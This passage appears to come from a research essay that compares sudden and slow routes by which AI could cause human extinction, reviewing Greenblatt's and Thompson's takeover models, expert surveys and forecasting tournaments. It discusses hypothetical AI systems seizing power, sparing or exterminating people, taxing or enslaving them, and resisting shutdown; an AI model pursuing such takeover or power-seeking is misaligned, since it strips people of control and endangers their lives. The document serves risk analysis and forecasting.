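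*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies a civilisation could still reach at about 4 billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI in the example would give up less than a ten-thousandth of one galaxy. If the shelters needed anything close to a billionth of its resources, that would be far too little, and the AI would let everyone die even though it cared about each of them.

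Greenblatt means the first kind of concern, which he thinks is fairly natural. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. People also spend more than $100,000 a year, about a billionth of the world's annual output, on helping monkeys. His critics see this concern as a peculiarity of human minds and see no particular reason to expect training to reproduce it. Human behaviour also gives mixed evidence about whether such concern prevents extinction. People have spent far more than a billionth of their income on conservation and have still driven species to extinction, usually when the land was worth more to someone for another purpose.

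### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Another critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. If people saw that industrial expansion was about to make the Earth uninhabitable, they would fight, and either stop the AI early or be wiped out as a threat. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down during an epidemic until they run out of staff and medicine, and an army protects civilians until it loses. The critic also doubts that AIs would always act rationally, since current systems sometimes misbehave erratically. An erratic AI might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

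The critic compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak for humanity as a whole because people are not all in one place like passengers in a crash. They live on different continents and islands and have different supplies of food. Greenblatt's AI might also move people into shelters before the expansion became dangerous, which would give them less reason to fight.

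The critic gives a 29 per cent chance to extinction or the survival of a tiny, powerless remnant, 8 per cent to a death toll between 1 and 99 per cent, and 63 per cent to fewer deaths than that. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die. This follows if one treats only the first two outcomes as takeovers and assumes that half of humanity dies in the second:

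(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

The calculation assumes that every takeover would kill many people. If takeovers that kill hardly anyone made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths after a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent. The 89 per cent is also not a probability of extinction, because the 29 per cent includes futures in which a few people survive.

### People as a source of income

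An AI could also spare people because they were useful to it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies economists' theories of predatory rulers to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In one version of his model, the AI is so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape. It can take everything they produce now, which leaves them with little reason to produce more, or it can tax them every year. Taking everything brings in S once and a smaller amount s in every later year, while taxation brings in T every year. The AI prefers taxation if

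δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it will tax people whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

But this requires that people remain worth taxing. If the AI could replace them with machines that brought in 60 a year from the same land, s would be 60, and no amount of patience would make taxation worthwhile. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in simple work, because the AI's computing power would have more valuable uses. This gives human labour some value, but perhaps less than the value of the land and energy people need to live. We can also infer little from the model about how well they would live, since Thompson accepts that an AI with a long-term interest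 in human output might keep slaves.

Greenblatt also thinks an AI's patience would help people, because a patient AI loses very little by waiting for them to reach shelter. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, so they have less reason to seek power. Greenblatt agrees that impatience makes a takeover less likely, and adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with people. Thompson warns that impatience could also make a powerful AI take resources in more harmful ways. Such a design might therefore make a takeover less likely, but make extinction more likely if a takeover happens.

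### When nobody seizes power

Greenblatt's 25 per cent doesn't automatically apply to a slow loss of control. His definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people, if the AIs mostly keep their side of the deals. A company that hands its management to an AI in return for higher profits is making such a deal, and gradual disempowerment could consist of millions of them. A slow loss of control also has no clear date from which to count his 300 years.

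Without a seizure of power, AIs have less reason to kill people to win, though automated police might still kill protesters. Fewer AIs may have active motives to kill, because many could be working as their developers intended. The danger from industrial expansion remains, and it may be harder to avoid than after a takeover. A single AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month. Suppose several AI-run companies each double in size every year. One that stops for a month to protect people ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals, and stays that far behind if they all grow at the same rate afterwards. If the companies double every month, the one that stops ends up half the size of its rivals.

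The companies could avoid this loss by agreeing to stop together. Greenblatt treats a race as dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. Very capable AIs might be good at reaching and enforcing agreements, but the systems that gain influence early in a slow transition could be much less capable.

Having many AIs also raises the chance that at least one cares about people. If each of ten systems has an independent 50 per cent chance of caring, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one does, but only a 0.1 per cent chance that all ten do. One caring system could supply people with food and shelter if the others left them alone, but a single indifferent system could poison the air or overheat the planet for everyone.

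Thompson finds that competition between AIs protects people, because each AI limits what it takes from them so that they don't leave for a rival that takes less. This works if the AIs compete for what people produce, but if they compete for the land and energy that people use, a rival has no reason to welcome new arrivals.

The share of available energy needed to keep people alive also changes over time. The 800 gigawatts of food energy that sustain eight billion people equal nearly a quarter of the world's present electricity output, and growing that food takes far more energy from sunlight. For a civilisation that captured all the Sun's light, 800 gigawatts would be about two parts in a quadrillion of its supply. After a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI, the period when people need a large share might be short. In a slow transition, people could spend decades competing with machines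 that made better use of the same land and power. They would still have votes and property at first, but any protection they secured for farmland or clean air would have to last until keeping them alive took only a small share of the available energy.

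## How likely sudden and slow routes are held to be

Researchers have published many estimates of the risk from AI, but they rarely say how much of it comes from sudden routes and how much from slow ones. The most direct evidence is a survey from August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had caused it. A sixth option covered everything else.

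| Scenario | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden |
| Influence-seeking | Many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence | Sudden |
| Measurable goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Slow |
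| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans | Usually sudden |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war | Either |

The last column is an interpretation of Clarke and colleagues' descriptions, because they did not sort the scenarios by speed. The influence-seeking scenario is the "bang" in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the measurable-goals scenario is the "whimper".

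The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. At least one person gave 70 per cent or more to each scenario, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

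Only one of the five scenarios is clearly slow, and its mean share of the risk was between 15 and 18 per cent. This does not show that slow routes make up about a sixth of the risk, because the share may depend on how many scenarios of each kind Clarke and colleagues chose to list. If they had divided the slow scenario into losses of economic, political and cultural influence, respondents might have given the three parts more in total than they gave the whole, as the experiments on unpacking suggest. The slow scenario also ends with people losing some influence, so the survey gives no figure for slow extinction.

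The definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI was unusually broad. In reply to readers, Clarke and colleagues confirmed that it included catastrophes that better use of AI would have prevented. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation in 2050 would count if a well-designed AI could have stopped it. They conceded that they should have told respondents this, and that overlap between the scenarios was a problem.

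The results also depended on who was surveyed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes fuller results that Clarke and colleagues had not published. People who worked on government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people with technical jobs gave more to failures of AI design. The difference seemed to be roughly 15 per cent against 10. Surveying more economists or sociologists might similarly increase the weight given to slow routes.

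### Later surveys by type of risk

No later survey appears to divide the probability of extinction between sudden and slow routes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. He surveyed 111 AI experts on their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Several concern AI systems with drives of their own, but none concerns people gradually losing economic or political influence. An expert who expects AI to remain a tool without goals would look unconcerned in most responses, yet could still expect people to hand over too much to it.

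The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* give a rough idea of which routes people think of. The most common story of how AI could cause an existential disaster was a takeover by misaligned AI. Some interviewees instead emphasised structural dangers, including extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions.

The nearest thing to an update of the 2020 survey covers smaller catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 types of risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Assuming no further safeguards, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, weapons and cyberattacks 21 per cent, and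 the concentration of power 18 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order means little.

The threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or comparable intangible harm. A cyberattack that ruined several banks could therefore count as one without killing anyone. Five years is also far too short for most slow routes. Overreliance on AI, an early stage of several of them, ranked only 20th of 24 for expected severity. But it came eighth when each expert could name three main concerns for the same period. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale missed, or that some risks outside their own field stood out more to them.

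### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

Better-known surveys ask for a single probability that covers several outcomes. In 2023 a team surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question beforehand, with a median between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried than most researchers, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023.

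In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median estimate was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent.

One respondent put extinction alone below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it, even if humans in their present form no longer existed. Another asked how far most people control their own lives today. The median combines different beliefs about the future with different readings of the question. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance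 of extinction after a takeover could use it to convert a takeover forecast into an extinction forecast, but it isn't possible to tell from these answers how much of each person's estimate came from takeovers.

A critic objected that the organisers had selected people who largely shared one outlook, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30 per cent of AI safety thinking. Widely read memos for the meeting had also argued for more work on people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then supported such work. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The objection is a good reason not to treat 25 per cent as the whole field's view, but even a representative sample would leave the split between extinction and disempowerment unknown.

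Published figures often blur this division further. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a Metaculus forecast that, in March 2026, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about three percentage points due to AI. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, with about ten percentage points due to AI, and describes this too as a probability of extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament, points out that Ord's figure covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive.

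Coverage for a mass audience also listed estimates of different outcomes together. In September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* included several such estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had earlier given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but he might think extinction less likely than Hubinger does, because things can go very badly without humanity dying out.

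### Forecasts of extinction alone

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that Hadshar describes. The participants were 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting mostly short-term political and economic questions. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, and its row for experts includes only those who specialised in AI.

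| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The threshold of 5,000 survivors is not quite extinction, but it is much closer to it than a million deaths. The experts' probability of near-extinction from AI by 2100 is a quarter of their probability of an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is about 18 per cent of theirs. For nuclear war, the superforecasters put near-extinction at 0.074 per cent and catastrophe at 4 per cent, a ratio of less than 2 per cent. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill almost everyone.

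Both questions leave out the slowest routes. If falling births halved the population by 2100, billions of people would be left, and there might never be a five-year period in which 10 per cent of people died. Neither question would then count the decline, even if it later ended in extinction. Nobody asked the forecasters how much of their estimates came from slow routes. Their teams discussed mechanisms including nanobots, biological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on supply chains, which suggests they thought mainly about sudden routes. Some also argued that AI systems might use up resources that people need or make the Earth uninhabitable, which could take much longer.

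In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They did not have to name a cause. The superforecasters' median estimate was 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, so they placed most of the risk after 2100. The experts' median rose only from 6 to 7 per cent, which puts most of the risk before 2100.

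The Forecasting Research Institute examined this disagreement in a second project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated and looked for evidence that might change their minds. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times as high.

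The gap was much smaller when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The two groups' medians were then 40 and 30 per cent. Because the institute changed both the deadline and the outcomes, it is unclear which change mattered more. But the sceptics clearly expected events to move more slowly, so a question that ends in 2100 leaves out almost all of what they fear. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

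Both projects predate the large advances in AI since 2023, so their figures are better evidence of why people disagreed than of what they would say today. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. In the tournament, people who were good at predicting the other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, but that skill may have little to do with predicting extinction itself.

### The same beliefs under three questions

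An invented example shows how strongly the question asked can affect the weight given to slow routes. Suppose someone thinks that, in the period up to 2100, there is a 3 per cent chance that AI causes extinction by a sudden route, a 5 per cent chance of a sudden takeover that leaves lasting survivors, and a 10 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment. Of that 10 per cent, 1 percentage point covers cases where people die out by 2100, and another 4 points cover cases where they die out later, by 2400. The cases don't overlap, and the person expects no further sudden extinctions after 2100.

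| Question | Sudden | Slow | Total | Slow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Extinction by 2400 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 62.5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 8% | 10% | 18% | 56% |

The person's beliefs are the same in every row. If one newspaper reported them as "4 per cent, mostly from sudden attacks" and another as "18 per cent, mostly from gradual change", readers would assume that two people disagreed.

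The later deadline raises the slow share because it includes four points of slow extinction that fall after 2100. The broader outcome raises it because all ten points of gradual disempowerment now count, though it also adds five points to the sudden routes.

A reader therefore needs to know both the outcome and the deadline before comparing two estimates. Even that may not be enough when an estimate combines outcomes. The 18 per cent total in the last row could consist of 17 points of extinction and one of disempowerment, and a government would prepare very differently for that than for a total made up mostly of disempowerment.

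### What favours each kind of route

Forecasting questions with deadlines favour sudden routes, even when a slow route has already made extinction certain. Suppose that by 2080 people have lost any chance of preventing their extinction, but the last person will not die until 2300. A forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 must exclude this case. Falling births are an extreme example, because even a very low birth rate would take centuries to cause extinction. Researchers could ask separately when extinction will become unavoidable, but it would be much harder to agree on whether that had happened.

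Some questions also depend on what caused the deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that asked about the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity from any cause, and separately about deaths directly caused by AI. If drones killed these people, the second question would be easy to answer. If they starved because thousands of firms had turned farmland over to data centres, one judge might blame AI and another the firms' owners. The word "directly" also makes some sudden routes harder to count, such as a war that governments would never have fought without AI.

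An early extinction also rules out a later one. Astral Codex Ten expressed surprise that war and misuse had not scored higher in the 2020 survey, since people could use AI to destroy the world before more futuristic scenarios had time to happen. But a 3 per cent chance of extinction in 2035 lowers the probability of a slow extinction in 2200 by only 3 per cent of its value, for instance from 5 per cent to 4.85 per cent.

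Slow routes to extinction can seem more likely than they are when their endings are vague. A forecaster who predicts that people will lose "some influence" could later point to many changes short of a disaster, whereas a prediction that everyone will be dead by a certain date leaves no room for reinterpretation. It is therefore easier to give the vague outcome a high probability, and readers may then carry that probability over to extinction. Even if permanent disempowerment is as bad as death, as some people believe, that gives no reason to think that disempowered people will die.

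Forecasters can also make a slow route look too likely by extending a trend for decades without allowing for reactions to it. Jedlička's example is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model accounts for limited resources but not for outside disruption. That may be a reasonable simplification over two years, but over 80 years it leaves out elections, wars, new laws and changes in what people want, any of which could stop the trend or speed it up.

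### Charismatic threats

Sudden routes also make better stories, and people tend to find an event more likely when they can easily picture it. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that this affects how people divide their concern among threats. They extend to threats the idea of charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber used for leaders whom others treat as having exceptional or superhuman powers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

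Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If worry about one danger grows, less remains for others. They fear that Skynet takes attention away from climate change, which they consider an uncharismatic threat to human survival. They compare this with conservation, where the Siberian tiger attracts far more concern than the sandy blind mole-rat.

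Agar and Vilaça distinguish between intrinsic causes of increased worry, which provide new evidence about a threat, and extrinsic ones, which don't. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a *Cordyceps* fungus infects people and nearly wipes out humanity. Good acting that makes viewers more afraid of fungi is an extrinsic cause, whereas a discovery that related fungi were infecting mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but suspect that films account for part of the increase in worry.

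They say that they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so their argument can't establish that people worry about it too much. An extrinsic cause can even bring worry closer to the right level. They mention *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film that drew attention to climate change despite its unrealistic sudden ice age. Charisma can also reduce concern. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that society might invest too little in AI safety partly because the risks sound strange, and a resemblance to *Terminator* doesn't make them sound less strange.

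Agar and Vilaça compare superintelligence mainly with climate change, not with slow routes that involve AI. They mention the displacement of workers as a subject that Skynet takes attention from, and in many slow routes the loss of influence begins with that displacement. An Axios article explaining what people fear from AI fits their account. It lists people with AI-designed weapons, systems that resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control, but it leaves out a gradual loss of influence. This is only one article, though, and Agar and Vilaça don't measure how much people worry about each threat.

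People can also have good reasons to worry more about a less likely risk. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but when they had an extra $10,000 to divide among risks, they gave AI the largest share. They may have thought existing spending on AI risk was too low. A person might also give more attention to a less likely route because others had neglected it.

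Agar and Vilaça's remedy is "imagination insurance", in which people with very different backgrounds collect as many possible causes of extinction as they can before anyone estimates probabilities. Agar got the idea partly from a visit to Tonga in 2019, where people discussed their future in ways entirely unfamiliar to him. He and Vilaça suggest that Hollywood has made the world's stories too similar, and that Tongans might think of dangers others would miss. This resembles the first half of a pre-mortem, with all of humanity in place of the project team.

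### When a slow change makes a sudden event fatal

Some routes combine slow and sudden change. People might gradually come to depend on AI for food and medicine, then die when a war or cyberattack disables it. One respondent at the 2026 summit thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and put most of the probability on later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. These routes count as sudden because most of the deaths follow quickly from an identifiable event, but that event might have killed far fewer people without the slow change before it.

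Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40 per cent chance that humanity becomes dependent on AI and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide shock while that is so or would have been so. The shock kills everyone 20 per cent of the time if people are dependent, and 1 per cent of the time if they aren't. The probability of extinction is

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0080 + 0.0006 = 0.0086.

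An analyst of sudden routes would count all 0.86 per cent, because every case involves a shock. An analyst of slow routes would count the 0.80 per cent in which people had become dependent. Adding the two results would give 1.66 per cent, almost twice the true figure.

The simplest way to avoid this is to put each future in exactly one of three groups: sudden without prior dependence, slow without a final shock, and mixed. The figures for the three groups can then be added safely. In the example, the mixed group has 0.80 per cent, the sudden group 0.06 per cent and the slow group zero.

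Clarke and colleagues instead told respondents to exclude a case from the measurable-goals scenario if the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. This prevents some double counting, but it counts every such mixed case as sudden. If people lost influence over 50 years and AI systems then seized what remained in a week, the case would not count toward the slow scenario.

For prevention, it may be more useful to ask how much removing each cause would reduce the risk. If nobody in the example became dependent, the probability of extinction would fall from 0.86 to 0.10 per cent, a reduction of 88 per cent. Without a shock, it would fall to zero, a reduction of 100 per cent. These reductions can't be treated as shares of the total risk. They add up to 188 per cent because removing either cause would prevent extinction in most of the same futures.

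A route can also start suddenly and end slowly. An AI might seize power in a few days and then let the population dwindle over three centuries. Measured by the deaths, this route is slow, but the last chance to prevent it comes before the takeover. An analyst who wants to know when to act should therefore record how fast control is lost separately from how fast people die.

### Giving both kinds a fair weight

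A fair comparison uses the same outcome and deadline for every route. If the outcome is extinction, a future in which people survive comfortably but without power doesn't count. The deadline has to be late enough for slow routes to finish. An analyst could report separate results for 2100 and 2400 to show how much the deadline affects them.

Each route needs a description of similar length and detail. A page about an engineered virus and a single line about "economic disempowerment" could make the virus seem more convincing. The analyst can test for this by giving one group of experts a detailed sudden route and a brief slow one, and another group the reverse. If the two groups' estimates differ greatly, they partly reflect how the routes were described rather than the evidence for them.

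The experts should estimate each step given the steps before it. Hadshar cites an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered AI systems that seek power in ways their developers never intended. Carlsmith put the chance that people could build sufficiently capable and affordable systems by 2070 at 65 per cent. Given that, there was an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to use them, then a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. Finally, there was a 65 per cent chance that some of these systems would seek power and cause great damage, such as losses of over $1 trillion. Together, these give

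0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135.

His overall figure for an existential catastrophe was 5 per cent, so he must have given the remaining steps a combined probability of about 37 per cent. Because the estimate is split into steps, a critic can dispute one of them instead of the total. But all the steps concern power-seeking systems, so estimating the likelihood of a slow route in which AI does what its owners want would require different steps.

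Multiplying steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In the 2023 project, the concerned group argued that survival, too, requires many things to go right. If survival depended on five conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance if the earlier ones are met, its probability would be 59 per cent. An analyst can estimate the probabilities of extinction and survival separately and, if they don't add up to 100 per cent, recheck the steps that caused the difference.

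The following table does this for extinction by 2200, with invented figures and three steps for each group of routes.

| Group | It begins | Most people die or are never born | Nobody survives | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, without dependence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| Mixed | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| Slow, without a final shock | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.6% |

The total probability is 1 per cent, and slow routes make up 60 per cent of it. If the chance that a slow decline leaves no survivors were 0.02 instead of 0.10, the probability of slow routes would fall to 0.12 per cent and their share to 23 per cent. Two people who disagree about the weight of slow routes may therefore be disagreeing about whether such a decline would reach every community that can feed itself, which is a much easier question to investigate.

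The table still leaves out routes that nobody has thought of. The 2020 survey suggests that these could account for a large share of the probability. Apart from superintelligence, almost all of its scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and respondents gave superintelligence an average of no more than 18 per cent. By their estimates, an analyst who listed only superintelligence in 2016 should have reserved more than 80 per cent for other scenarios. The respondents may have been wrong, and a scenario can become prominent because it is fashionable. Still, "other scenarios" received the highest median of the six options, and most of those that respondents described had never been described in public.

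Suppose the analyst reserves a quarter of the total risk for routes missing from the table. The 1 per cent in the table is then three-quarters of the risk, so the total is about 1.33 per cent. The slow routes in the table make up 45 per cent of that total. If all the missing routes are also slow, the slow share rises to 70 per cent.
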